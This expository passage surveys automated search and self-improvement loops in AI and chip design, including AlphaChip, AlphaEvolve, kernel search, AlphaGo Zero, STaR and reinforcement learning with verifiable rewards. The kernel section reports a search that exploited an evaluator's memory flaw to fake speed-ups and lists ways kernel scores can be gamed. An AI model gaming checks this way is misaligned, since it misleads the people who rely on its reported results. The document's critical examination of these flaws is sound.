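Markov's critique appeared again in *Communications of the ACM* in November 2024, and the Google team replied with *That Chip Has Sailed*. Most of the reply concerns how Cheng and colleagues ran AlphaChip. Their agent had not practised on other blocks, which removed the method's main advantage. It used 26 processes to collect experience instead of 512, and 8 GPUs instead of 16, and its training stopped too early on at least four designs. The designs also used older manufacturing processes, in which congestion behaves differently. In the *Nature* team's test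 on Ariane, an open-source processor, an agent without practice took 48 hours to approach the result that a practised one achieved in six.

Cheng and colleagues repeated their study with these objections in mind, and a peer-reviewed journal accepted the new version in December 2025. They started from Google's released weights, used 256 collecting processes and doubled the recommended amount of training. They also added designs for 7-nanometre processes, including the version of Ariane that Google had made public. The table gives their results for that version of Ariane. Lower numbers are better throughout, and the cost is AlphaChip's combination of wire length, density and congestion.

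| Method | Cost | Estimated wire length | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip with Google's weights | 0.761 | 0.94 m | 55 hours |
| Simulated annealing | 0.750 | 0.80 m | 11 hours |
| RePlAce | 1.219 | 0.95 m | 2 minutes |
| Commercial program | 0.946 | 0.75 m | 1 minute |
| Human experts | 1.126 | 0.93 m | – |

AlphaChip scored better than the best result in Google's own repository, which suggests that Cheng and colleagues had trained it properly. Their version of annealing runs 80 copies at once. It stops them nine times, each time replacing all the layouts with copies of the best eight.

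They also tested three other designs, each in three manufacturing processes. Annealing's layouts had the lowest cost in six of the nine cases and AlphaChip's in three. After full routing, the commercial program's layouts had the shortest wires in eight. AlphaChip beat annealing on total timing error in more than half the cases.

The new experiments partly support Google's claim that practice helps. When Cheng and colleagues joined four copies of Ariane into a design with 532 macros, an agent trained from scratch failed to learn, but one that started with Google's weights succeeded. Its result was still slightly worse than annealing's, and it took 189 hours, compared with 10 for annealing. On single copies of Ariane, practice saved little time. Training was also unstable. Of two runs with identical settings on the same machine, one could succeed and the other fail.

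AlphaChip's evaluator may be part of the problem. Cheng and colleagues compared the rankings of 30 AlphaChip layouts with fairly low costs, first by cost and then by results after full routing. Their correlations imply that the layout with the lower cost had shorter wires in about 70% of pairs, but a smaller total timing error in only about 55%, which is little better than chance. Goldie and colleagues had already responded to a similar finding in the earlier study. They argue that stand-in measures like this cost often correlate only weakly with the real goal, and give the example of language models, which are trained to predict the next word.

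Neither side's evidence settles how AlphaChip compares with other programs on the chips it was built for. In Google's blind test on 20 TPU blocks in May 2020, AlphaChip beat one commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the rest tied. Outsiders cannot check this because the blocks are secret and standard software licences forbid public comparisons. Cheng and colleagues published what is needed to repeat most of their tests, but Google trained its weights on TPU blocks, and its researchers recommend training on blocks similar to the target. When Cheng and colleagues tried this with variants of their own designs, the results were worse than with Google's weights. The team also left out a newer option that places standard cells better, because they wanted to test the original claims.

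As of November 2025, there was no known published reproduction of AlphaChip's results by anyone outside Google. AlphaChip's layouts are evidently good enough for Google to use in expensive chips, but the claim that it outperforms the best conventional software has much weaker support.

### Smaller adders and faster masks

*PrefixRL* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2022) applied reinforcement learning to a much smaller target, the circuits that add two numbers. Carries make addition slow. In 999 + 1, each digit of the sum depends on the carry from the digit to its right, and a simple 64-bit adder has the same problem over 64 positions. Designers can shorten the delay by combining the carry signals of neighbouring positions in pairs, then combining the pairs, and so on. This tree needs only six levels for 64 positions, because 2⁶ = 64. Many different trees are possible, and the faster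 ones usually take up more area.

The agent changes the tree one node at a time, and its environment allows only valid circuits. A synthesis program then builds the adder and measures its area and delay, so the agent's reward reflects the finished circuit much more closely than AlphaChip's does. The new adders were up to 16.0% smaller than existing designs of equal speed for 32-bit numbers, and up to 30.2% smaller for 64-bit numbers.

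NVIDIA's newest GPUs in July 2022 contained nearly 13,000 circuits made by reinforcement learning, according to *A Year of AI Increasing AI Progress* (2022). That number counts every copy on the chip, so there were far fewer distinct designs. NVIDIA trained the agent on its own GPUs, which makes this loop more direct than Google's, but adders are a small part of a GPU. If they took up 2% of the area, making them 30% smaller would shrink the chip by 0.6%. (AlphaEvolve, a search program that the next section covers, later simplified a circuit in a TPU.)

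GPUs also help make the masks for later GPUs. Light blurs the smallest details on a chip, so a mask with exactly the intended shapes would print the wrong ones. Software simulates the blur and adjusts the mask until the simulated result matches the layout. GPUs suit this calculation because different parts of a mask can be processed at the same time.

In March 2023, NVIDIA announced cuLitho, its software for computing chip masks. The company claimed that 500 of its eight-GPU systems could do the work of 40,000 systems with ordinary processors, and that a mask that used to take two weeks would be ready overnight. In 2024 it said that TSMC, which manufactures its chips, was putting cuLitho into production. According to NVIDIA, its H100 GPU needs 89 masks. The time saved per chip is probably weeks rather than 89 times two weeks, since a factory can compute several masks at once and start on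 the lower layers before the last masks are ready.

### Agents that design whole processors

AlphaChip and PrefixRL each handle one step of chip design, and people do the rest. More recent projects try to cover the whole path from specification to layout. In 2023 researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reported that a program had designed a processor in five hours from examples of correct inputs and outputs. The manufactured chip ran Linux at about the speed of an Intel processor from 1991.

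Newer systems use language models. The survey *The Dawn of Agentic EDA* (2025) covers agents for separate design steps, such as VerilogCoder, which writes hardware descriptions, and ChatEDA, which operates design tools. In March 2026 the start-up Verkor reported that its agent had turned a 219-word specification into the complete layout of a small processor in 12 hours. The layout followed the rules of ASAP7, an academic model of a 7-nanometre process that no factory runs, so the processor's speed was only simulated. The processor is also far simpler than a TPU or a GPU.

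The companies that sell design software make larger claims. Synopsys said in 2023 that customers had taped out 100 chips with its layout optimiser DSO.ai, with up to 25% lower power and more than three times the productivity. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) records that in February 2026 Cadence launched ChipStack, an "AI Super Agent" for design and verification, and Siemens launched agents for its verification software Questa One. These are sales announcements, and the best results from selected customers are weak evidence of how the average project performs.

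Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded Ricursive Intelligence, named after the loop it hopes to build, in which AI designs chips that train better AI. In January 2026 the company raised $300 million at a valuation of $4 billion. The funding shows investors' confidence in the plan, but it isn't evidence of how much each cycle of the loop would gain.

### How long a turn takes

Mirhoseini and colleagues wrote in a 2020 preprint that chips take years to design, so engineers have to guess what AI models will need two to five years later. The wait continues after the design is finished. The table compares the tape-out dates Goldie and colleagues list for AlphaChip's layouts with the dates Google publicly announced each TPU.

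| Chip | Tape-out | Announcement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v5e | August 2020 | August 2023 | 36 months |
| TPU v5p | September 2021 | December 2023 | 27 months |
| Trillium | October 2022 | May 2024 | 19 months |

The gaps are a rough guide to when the chips came into use. Google may have used some of them in its own data centres before announcing them, while Trillium did not become generally available to customers until December 2024. Successive turns also overlap. The tape-outs came 13 months apart, and Trillium's layout was finished before Google had announced either of the other two chips. So a company can release a new chip every year even if each takes three or four years, but the newest chips arrive too late to help design the next generation.

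Amdahl's law limits the speed-up from faster design software. Suppose one turn of the loop takes 40 months: 18 for design and checking, four for masks and wafers, and 18 for packaging, testing, building servers and installing them. If floorplanning takes two of the design months and a program cuts that to zero, the turn takes 38 months, a speed-up of 1.05. If agents did all the design and checking instantly, the turn would still take 22 months.

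Better software can do little to shorten the time a wafer spends in the factory, which is around three months for an advanced chip. Each layer goes on top of the last, and the machines need time to deposit material, expose it to light and etch it away. Simulation may save more time than faster layout because it can catch more faults before tape-out, when the design is sent to be manufactured. If engineers find a serious fault in the finished chip, they have to order new masks and send more wafers through the factory, which adds months.

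## Automated search for faster code and better training algorithms

A new chip takes years to make, but a computer can test new software in seconds or hours, so developers can improve code by search. A generator proposes changed versions of a program, an evaluator runs and scores each one, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. The generator may be a program that makes random changes, a neural network, or a language model. Simulated annealing improves a chip layout in much the same way.

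AI developers have applied automated search to the structure of neural networks, the rules that train them, and the code that runs them.

### Architectures and optimisers

A neural network's architecture is the arrangement of its layers and connections. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one network to propose architectures for others. The system trained each proposed network to classify small images, tested it on images not used in training, and used the accuracy as the reward. It trained 12,800 networks, using up to 800 GPUs at a time, and the best was about as accurate as the best hand-designed networks of the day.

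Methods that needed less computation followed, but in 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar found that picking architectures at random from the same set of options worked about as well as leading search methods. People had chosen those options and already left out most of the bad ones. By April 2023, researchers were also using GPT-4 to generate architectures, in a case Woodside lists.

Some of the results came into general use. EfficientNet, a family of image classifiers from 2019, began as a small network found by search, which people then enlarged using a rule they had devised. A 2017 search produced Swish, a formula that other researchers had already proposed by hand. It multiplies a number x by a value that rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as x increases. Meta's Llama and many other language models use it inside their layers. People designed the transformer, the architecture on which nearly all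 these models are based.

An optimiser is the rule for how much to change each weight during training. VeLO, which Google researchers presented in 2022, replaces this rule with a small neural network. They spent about 4,000 TPU-months training it on a wide range of tasks so that users would not have to tune any settings. On half of the 83 small tasks in the team's own benchmark, it was more than four times as fast as a tuned version of Adam, the standard optimiser. It did poorly on models and training runs much larger than those it was trained on. A 2023 re-examination by other researchers did not confirm its advantage, and VeLO did not enter general use.

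Lion, from 2023, is a short formula that a search found by mutating the code of AdamW, a common variant of Adam. The search scored candidates on small, quick training tasks. Its authors then tested promising ones on larger tasks and stripped the winner of unnecessary lines. Leaving out a term that keeps weights small, each step is

w ← w − η · sign(0.9m + 0.1g),

where w is a weight, g is its current gradient (the direction and steepness in which the error rises), m is a running average of past gradients, and η is the step size. Every weight moves by the same amount, whether its gradient is large or tiny. Lion stores one running average per weight where Adam stores two, which saves memory.

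Google used Lion in its search advertising, and MosaicML used it to train its language model MPT-7B. But AdamW remained the usual choice for language models, and when some developers switched from it in 2025, they chose Muon, a human-designed optimizer.

### AlphaTensor, AlphaDev and FunSearch

DeepMind's AlphaTensor (2022) searched for ways to multiply matrices, or grids of numbers, in fewer steps. Matrix multiplication makes up most of a neural network's computation. The standard method for two 4 × 4 matrices takes 64 multiplications of single numbers, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaTensor found one that takes 47, but it works only in arithmetic modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1, so it can't be used to train ordinary networks.

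AlphaDev (2023) built sorting routines one machine instruction at a time. Its routines for very short lists were added to LLVM's standard C++ library. They made sorting up to 70% faster on short lists, but about 1.7% faster on lists of more than 250,000 items.

FunSearch (2023) used a language model to generate programs and found new constructions in combinatorics, the mathematics of arrangements. It could rewrite only one short function and needed millions of samples from the model. It did no better with a larger model, so a stronger one would not have improved its search.

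### How AlphaEvolve works

Google DeepMind announced its successor, AlphaEvolve, in May 2025. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that changes hundreds of lines of code at once, in any programming language, and typically needs thousands of samples.

The user supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and writes a function that scores the result. The first version can be crude. Each round then has four steps:

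1. AlphaEvolve picks a program from its database, along with a few other good ones for inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores. The prompt can also contain instructions, equations or research papers.
2. A language model proposes changes, written as passages to find and their replacements. The 2025 version used two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash for many quick ideas and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro for occasional better ones.
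3. The evaluator runs the new program, usually on easy tests first, so that a bad candidate fails cheaply.
4. The program goes into the database with its scores.

The paper's example program is an image classifier. The model's proposed edits add layers and replace Adam with AdamW, and the evaluator then trains and tests the edited classifier.

AlphaEvolve borrows from two older methods to keep its database of programs varied, because a search that kept only the top scorer could get stuck on one approach. One method keeps the best program of each kind, for example the best short one and the best long one. The other lets several populations of programs develop separately. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies the system to encryption code, and only correct programs near the top of the ranking enter the database.

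Novikov and colleagues disabled parts of AlphaEvolve to see which ones mattered. On a matrix-multiplication task, results were worse when the model always started from the original program, when it received no background on the problem, and when only the small language model was available. So AlphaEvolve, unlike FunSearch, benefits from better models. The small-model comparison resembles a swap test because the computing budget was the same, but it compares a small model with a mixture that includes a larger one of the same generation, not an earlier Gemini with a later one.

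### Four uses inside Google

The paper reports four results that bear on Google's own computing.

| Target | Change | Reported gain | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre scheduling | A formula for choosing machines | 0.7% of computing capacity recovered | Workloads kept out of the search, then live measurements |
| Gemini training kernel | A rule for dividing matrices into blocks | Kernel 23% faster, training time 1% shorter | Matrix shapes kept out of the search |
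| TPU arithmetic circuit | Unnecessary bits removed | None given | Formal checks and TPU designers |
| FlashAttention on GPUs | Code that a compiler had produced | Kernel 32% faster, surrounding code 15% faster | Random inputs, then human experts |

The scheduling problem is that a machine can run out of processors while much of its memory is still free, or the reverse, and no further job will fit. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that a new job would use, and m the share of its free memory. AlphaEvolve's formula gives the machine a score of

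−(c + m + m/c + c/m),

and the job goes to the machine with the highest score. Suppose a job needs 2 processors and 8 GB of memory. A machine with 4 processors and 16 GB free scores −3, because c and m are both 0.5. One with 4 processors and 64 GB free scores about −4.9, because the job would use half its processors but only an eighth of its memory. The last two terms favour machines that the job would fill evenly.

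The formula only ranks machines that Google's scheduler has already approved for a job, so a bad one could waste capacity but could not put the job on an unsuitable machine. According to Google DeepMind's public announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the formula had been in use for more than a year by May 2025. This result is the best supported of the four because live measurements agreed with the simulator that guided the search.

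The second result concerns a kernel, a small, heavily used program that carries out one operation on an AI chip. The chip's fastest memory can't hold whole matrices, so the kernel multiplies them block by block, and the best block size depends on the matrices' shape. To write a rule for choosing the size, AlphaEvolve used half of the shapes that came up in Google developers' work, and the team tested the rule on the other half. The work took days, while engineers would have needed several months according to the paper, or weeks according to the announcement.

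The two reported gains reveal how much of the training time the kernel took. If its share was p and it became 1.23 times as fast, Amdahl's law gives the share of time saved as

p − p/1.23 = 0.187p.

Setting this equal to 0.01 gives p = 0.053, so the kernel took about 5% of the training time, and even an infinitely fast version would have shortened training by only that much. These numbers are approximate because the 1% is rounded.

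For comparison, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about threefold a year, meaning that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls by two thirds. Achieving that through 1% savings alone would take about 109 of them a year, or roughly one every three days. That rate is more plausible than it sounds, because the paper attributes most of the growth to many small changes that add up, of which a single faster kernel would be just one.

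The circuit was part of the TPU's matrix-multiplication unit. Google put the simplified version into an upcoming TPU. The synthesis tools that process the design at a later stage also found the same saving independently, so the finished chip would probably have been much the same without AlphaEvolve.

FlashAttention is a widely used kernel for attention, the operation a transformer uses to relate each word to the others. AlphaEvolve edited a version of its code that a compiler had already optimised and that engineers do not normally touch. The speedup was for one configuration of a model serving users on GPUs, so it would lower the cost of using models but would not shorten training.

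AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's method. Gemini's faster training came from the new rule rather than this discovery. The rule changed only the size of the blocks, and the kernel carried out the same multiplication as before.

These results form a kind of loop, in which Gemini helped speed up its own training and a better Gemini improves AlphaEvolve's search. But the speedup makes the next model only about 1% cheaper to train, and doesn't make it more capable unless Google spends the savings on more training. Novikov and colleagues call the gains "moderate" and say each pass through the loop takes months. They suggest training the next Gemini on what AlphaEvolve has found as a more direct way to improve it.

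### Later results and compiler heuristics

A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a regular tool in designing the next TPUs. Jeff Dean, the chief scientist, said one of its circuits was so counterintuitive yet efficient that Google built it into the silicon. AlphaEvolve also found better rules for which data to keep in fast memory in two days, a task that had taken people months, and cut unnecessary writes to Google's Spanner database by 20%. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest transformers. Google published these figures about its own product with few details about the baselines, and none of them measures how much faster Gemini's training has become since 2025.

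The same account credits AlphaEvolve with insights that made software nearly 9% smaller. That figure closely matches the result reported for *Magellan*, a system from Google and Cornell University that uses AlphaEvolve to write compiler heuristics. *Magellan* mainly targets inlining decisions, replacing the neural network that MLGO trained for them with ordinary C++ code. The language model writes the logic, and a separate tuning program sets the numerical thresholds. Dividing the work this way lowered the share of failed candidates from over 65% to 13%.

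On one Google search program, the best rules produced a file more than 5% smaller than LLVM's standard rules did. They took 143 lines of code, compared with 2,115 for LLVM's, which also serve other goals. On more than ten other programs, the new rules shrank files by 8.79% on average, compared with 8.52% for the neural network Google was already using. For Google, the new rules made files only about 0.3% smaller than before, and the greater benefit may be code that engineers can read and maintain.

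Making programs faster was much harder. The team scored each candidate by the speed of the Clang compiler, a test close to Wirth's measure. Both searches started from a rule that never inlines anything. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search stalled after 60 rounds at 2.4% slower than LLVM's own rules. With the newer Gemini 3 Pro, it stalled after 100 rounds, or roughly a week, at about the same speed as LLVM's rules. The search beat LLVM's rules, by 0.61%, only when Gemini 3 Pro started from Gemini 2.5 Pro's best code.

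The first two runs come close to a swap test. The newer model did better, but it had more rounds, and there was only one run of each. The third run suggests that the starting point can matter as much as the model. The 0.61% gain on the program that guided the search is small enough that some of it could be luck.

In early tests on XLA, Google's compiler for machine learning, *Magellan* wrote rules for dividing a model's work among TPUs. After a week, the rules were about as good as the top entries in a public contest.

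Other teams have built similar systems. The open-source *CodeEvolve* (2025) matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks, so the method evidently does not depend on Google's own models or code.

### Kernels written by language models

AlphaEvolve's kernel result was safe because the search could change only the block sizes. A kernel written entirely by a language model may be fast but wrong, so the evaluator has to check that it is correct.

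*KernelBench*, which researchers at Stanford University published in February 2025, contains 250 tasks, from single operations to whole small networks. Each task has a reference program in PyTorch, the most common software library for building neural networks. A new kernel earns credit for speed only if its outputs match the reference program's on random inputs. The best models at the time matched PyTorch's speed on fewer than 20% of the tasks with one attempt at each.

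That same month, the Tokyo start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary system that wrote kernels for NVIDIA's GPUs. The company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over PyTorch for common operations. Within a day or so, outsiders had rerun some of the kernels and found that one, supposedly 150 times as fast as the reference, was three times slower.

Sakana confirmed that the evaluation code handled memory incorrectly. The reference program's correct answer could still be in memory when the new kernel ran, so a kernel could pass without doing the calculation. Such a kernel does almost nothing and runs very fast, so the search kept it. A search that tries thousands of programs will find flaws in its evaluator along with real improvements, even if nobody intends it to, and exploiting a flaw often scores higher. Sakana withdrew the claims, and later that year its researchers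 published a stricter set of tests.

A kernel's score can go wrong in several other ways:

- A processor hands work to the GPU and carries on without waiting. A timer that stops too early measures only the handover.
- Some tasks give nearly the same output whatever the input is, so a kernel can return a constant and pass.
- If the test always uses the same matrix size, a kernel can be correct for that size and wrong for others.
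- The comparison may be with an ordinary PyTorch program that nobody has tried to optimise. Beating it by a factor of three says little about whether a kernel would improve one that specialists have tuned for months.

More careful tests have given smaller figures. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, removed faulty tasks from *KernelBench* in early 2025 and found an average speed-up of about 1.8 times with the best models. In December 2025 Meta reported that its system KernelEvolve had solved all 250 tasks correctly. Passing every task shows that the code works on the test inputs, but not how much time it would save in a large training run. The 1% reduction in Gemini's training time is a more useful measure of such savings than any speed-up of a single kernel.

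### What the evaluator can score

Chen and colleagues rank evaluators by reliability, from formal proof checkers at the top to a model's opinion of its own work at the bottom, and observe that the strongest results in self-improvement come from loops that use evaluators near the top. Kernels are well suited to search because a computer can run one in a fraction of a second, compare its output with a known answer, and measure how long it took.

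When a program cannot be run, agents can check improvements to it by proof. In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported that teams of Gemini 4 agents had improved programs for quantum computers, according to Infobae's *Google usó agentes de IA para abaratar hasta 11,8 veces un cálculo* (2026). No existing machine can run these programs, so the agents had to prove each result in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, before other agents could build on it. The improvements cut the computing resources needed for one nuclear fusion calculation by a factor of 11.8. The figures are the company's own, and its researchers credit their knowledge of quantum algorithms as well as the agents.

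Slow tests limit a search even when they are accurate. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 hours of computing on each candidate. For 2,000 candidates, that comes to 200,000 hours, or a little over eight days on 1,000 machines. A full training run of a large language model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, so nobody can score 2,000 of those. Searches for architectures and optimisers test candidates on small models instead, but a change that helps a small model may not help a large one, as happened with VeLO.

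Some goals are hard to express as a score. AlphaEvolve can use a language model to grade qualities such as simplicity, but this replaces verification with a model's judgement. Even in mathematics, where checking is easy, writing the right score can be the hardest part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts who used AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months discovering constraints they had not thought to state. A search would return a solution that scored well but was not what they wanted, so they would change the score and run it again. The search was a closed loop, but revising the score required a person who could recognise a useless answer.

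## Learning from a system's own attempts when answers can be checked

AlphaEvolve improves programs, but the language model that proposes them does not change during a search. A loop can also improve the model itself by updating its weights. The system attempts a task many times, a verifier checks each attempt, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The next round starts from a system that succeeds more often. The oldest loops of this kind use self-play, in which a program learns a game by playing against itself.

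### Checkers and backgammon

Samuel (1959), in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, reported that after 8 or 10 hours of machine time, his program had learned to play better than he did. It scored each position with a weighted sum of board features that he had listed in advance. Two copies of the program, Alpha and Beta, played each other. Alpha adjusted its weights during play, while Beta kept the same weights for a whole game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's weights. If Alpha lost too often, the program set Alpha's largest weight to zero. Samuel later required Alpha to win a majority of games before Beta received its weights, so that one lucky win would not be enough.

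A win does not show which moves were good, so Alpha also learned by looking ahead. It compared its first score for a position with one it calculated later by looking several moves further, and adjusted its weights to bring the first score closer to the second.

In *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*, Tesauro (1995) used a similar idea to train a neural network to play backgammon. If the network gave White a 60% chance of winning and then 70% one move later, training raised the earlier estimate. After the last move, the actual result replaced the next estimate.

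The network began with random weights, and its first games could last thousands of moves. After 200,000 games, a version that received only the positions of the pieces was about as good as Neurogammon, Tesauro's earlier program, which had learned from expert games. Adding Neurogammon's hand-designed features made TD-Gammon much stronger. Version 1.0 lost 13 points over 51 games against top players, and version 2.1 lost one point over 40 games against the former world champion Bill Robertie. The later versions also looked further ahead during a game, so self-play accounts for only part of that progress. According to a wiki article, *TD Gammon*, a network with 80 internal units stopped improving after about 1.5 million games.

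Tesauro thought the dice in backgammon helped his program learn by forcing it into varied positions. Without dice, a program playing itself can keep returning to a narrow set of positions and learn a strategy that works only in them. Earlier self-play programs for checkers and Go had this problem.

### AlphaGo Zero

Go has no dice, and in 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned it from random play. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single neural network that takes in the board and gives two outputs: a probability p for each move and an estimate v of who will win. The loop has four steps:

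1. **Search.** Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. They favour moves that have led to good positions so far, with a bonus for moves that the network considers likely and the search has rarely tried. The share of simulations that go to each move gives a new set of probabilities, π.
2. **Play.** The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself, choosing its moves from π. The rules determine the result z, which is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss.
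3. **Train.** Training adjusts the weights to reduce (z − v)² − π·log p, plus a small penalty on large weights. This moves v towards the actual result and p towards the search's probabilities.
4. **Compare.** After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one. If it wins more than 55%, it takes over and generates the next games.

Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the positions after it turn out well and the search spends 60% of its simulations on it. Training then pushes the network's probability towards 60%. The next search in a similar position tries that move early and can use its simulations to look deeper.

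A new network that is only as strong as the old one has about a 2% chance of passing the 55% threshold by luck.

The first run took three days and produced 4.9 million games, in about 200 batches of 25,000. If a game lasts around 200 moves at 0.4 seconds each, playing the games one at a time would have taken 12 years, so the run must have played about 1,500 games at once. A second run, with twice as many blocks of layers, took 40 days and produced 29 million games. The table gives the second run's final rating on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games.

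| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero after 40 days | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master, which started from human games | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat Fan Hui in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network without search | 3,055 |

After 40 days of training, search still added more than 2,100 rating points to the network's own play. The network therefore had a much stronger player to imitate, but its gains had slowed long before. In the three-day run, the program's rating rose steeply on the first day, passed AlphaGo Lee's after 36 hours, and rose much more slowly on the third day. The larger network reached a higher rating, so the smaller network's size probably explains part of the slowdown in the three-day run.

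People chose the larger network, and the loop could not redesign it. In a separate comparison, Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the network's architecture each added about 600 points, more than AlphaGo Zero's lead over AlphaGo Master.

The rules of Go serve as the verifier. They determine which moves are legal, how each move changes the board, and who has won, so the program can play millions of games without a person judging any of them. In self-play, the opponent is always about as strong as the learner, so there are wins and losses to learn from at every stage, beginning with random play. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) applied a similar method to two other games with exact rules.

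### STaR and the answer key

Most questions that people ask a language model have no rules that decide who won. Some have an answer key, which can check the final answer but not the reasoning. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, built a loop around this kind of check. Its general form, which researchers often call rejection sampling, starts with a model M₀ and a set of problems with known answers. Round n goes as follows:

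1. Model Mₙ₋₁ writes k attempts at each problem, with its reasoning and a final answer.
2. The verifier compares each final answer with the key.
3. The loop keeps the correct attempts, often up to a limit per problem, and discards the rest.
4. Training on the kept attempts produces Mₙ.
5. The loop stops when the score on held-out problems no longer rises.

STaR makes one attempt per problem and retrains from the original model each round to avoid overfitting. When the model gets a problem wrong, STaR gives it the correct answer as a hint and has it write reasoning that leads to that answer. STaR then adds this reasoning to the training data without the hint.

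Zelikman and colleagues tested the loop on GPT-J, a small language model with 6 billion weights. On multiple-choice questions about everyday life, accuracy rose from 36.6% to 72.5%. The second figure comes from the best round, so it may include a little luck. The same model trained to give answers without reasoning reached 60.0%. On school maths problems, accuracy rose only from 3.1% to 10.7% after dozens of rounds. By the end, the model was learning from 28.7% of the training problems, because it had no correct solutions to the others.

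STaR needs a model that already succeeds sometimes. GPT-2, an older and smaller model, could not get started even on addition.

### One round in numbers

In an invented example, a model attempts each of 1,000 problems eight times. The problems fall into three groups, and every problem in a group has the same number of correct attempts.

| Problems | Correct attempts per problem | Correct attempts in total | Kept, at most two per problem |
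|---|---|---|---|
| 300 easy | 6 of 8 | 1,800 | 600 |
| 400 medium | 2 of 8 | 800 | 800 |
| 300 hard | 0 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| All 1,000 | – | 2,600 of 8,000 (32.5%) | 1,400 |

If the loop kept every correct attempt, the easy problems would supply 69% of the training data, although the model has least to learn from them. Keeping at most two correct attempts per problem lowers their share to 43%. Training on the 1,400 attempts might raise the model to seven correct attempts on each easy problem and four on each medium one, and perhaps 30 hard problems would get one correct attempt each. Overall, 46.6% of attempts would then be correct, and those 30 would be the first examples of how to solve hard problems. If no hard problem got a correct attempt, the gains would stop once the model had mastered the other 700 problems.

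Checking answers against a key can also let through bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer. If the hard problems were multiple-choice questions with five options and the model guessed at random, about 480 of its 2,400 attempts would be correct. The loop would then train the model on reasoning that has nothing to do with the answer. When Zelikman and colleagues made their model's outputs more random to solve more problems, it produced more right answers with wrong reasoning and performed worse after training.

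### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Rejection sampling discards failed attempts, while reinforcement learning uses them to make similar failures less likely. When a fixed check supplies the reward, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

The Chinese company DeepSeek used it to train R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025. The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and each answer receives a reward r, for instance 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. The size of the adjustment depends on the answer's advantage,

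A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

If two of eight answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If six are correct, the advantages are 0.58 for correct answers and −1.73 for wrong ones. A correct answer therefore counts for more when correct answers are rare. If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem, just as in rejection sampling.

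DeepSeek first applied this to a model that had no special training in reasoning. It scored attempts with fixed rules, comparing maths answers with a key and running programs against tests. It avoided a trained reward model because the language model might learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The output of the resulting model, R1-Zero, was sometimes hard to read and mixed languages, since the reward depended mainly on the answer.

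To build R1, DeepSeek's researchers trained a model on thousands of readable examples, applied reinforcement learning, and used the resulting model to write new solutions. They kept about 600,000 reasoning samples, retrained the original model on these and other data, and applied reinforcement learning again. The checking within each stage was automatic, but people chose the stages and decided when to move on.

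The training process can undo its own gains even when the verifier is correct. The survey by Chen and colleagues describes training runs on programming problems in which the success rate rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, although the tests gave reliable rewards throughout.

### Systems that set their own problems

A model stops learning from a fixed set of problems once it can solve all those within its reach. Self-play in Go avoids this because the opponent improves too. Researchers have tried to get the same effect by having a model set its own problems. *SPADE* (2026) traces this idea to a 2017 method in which one agent proposes challenges and another solves them.

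Absolute Zero, which Andrew Zhao and colleagues presented in May 2025, uses one language model as both proposer and solver. The model writes short Python programs and turns them into puzzles by hiding the program, its input or its output. Running the program gives the correct output, so answers can be checked exactly. If the solver's success rate on a puzzle is p, the proposer's reward is 1 − p, but impossible puzzles earn nothing. For example, a puzzle the solver gets right a quarter of the time earns 0.75.

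The researchers provided no problems for this training. The average score of a coding model with 7 billion weights on standard maths and programming tests rose from 40.2 to 50.4. The gain was 5.7 points for a 3-billion-weight model and 13.2 for one with 14 billion. The loop did not use these tests, but the models had already learned from vast amounts of human text and code.

R-Zero, from August 2025, starts with two copies of a model, a challenger and a solver. The challenger gets the highest reward for questions on which about half of the solver's answers agree. Its questions are in ordinary language and no program can supply the answers, so the loop treats the solver's most common answer as correct. The table gives average scores on maths benchmarks for two sizes of the open model Qwen3.

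| Round | 4 billion weights | 8 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 42.58 | 49.18 |
| 1 | 48.06 | 53.39 |
| 2 | 48.44 | 53.84 |
| 3 | 49.07 | 54.69 |

More than three quarters of each model's total gain came in the first round. The questions became harder over the three rounds, and the share of majority answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63%, so more of the answers the solver learned from were wrong.

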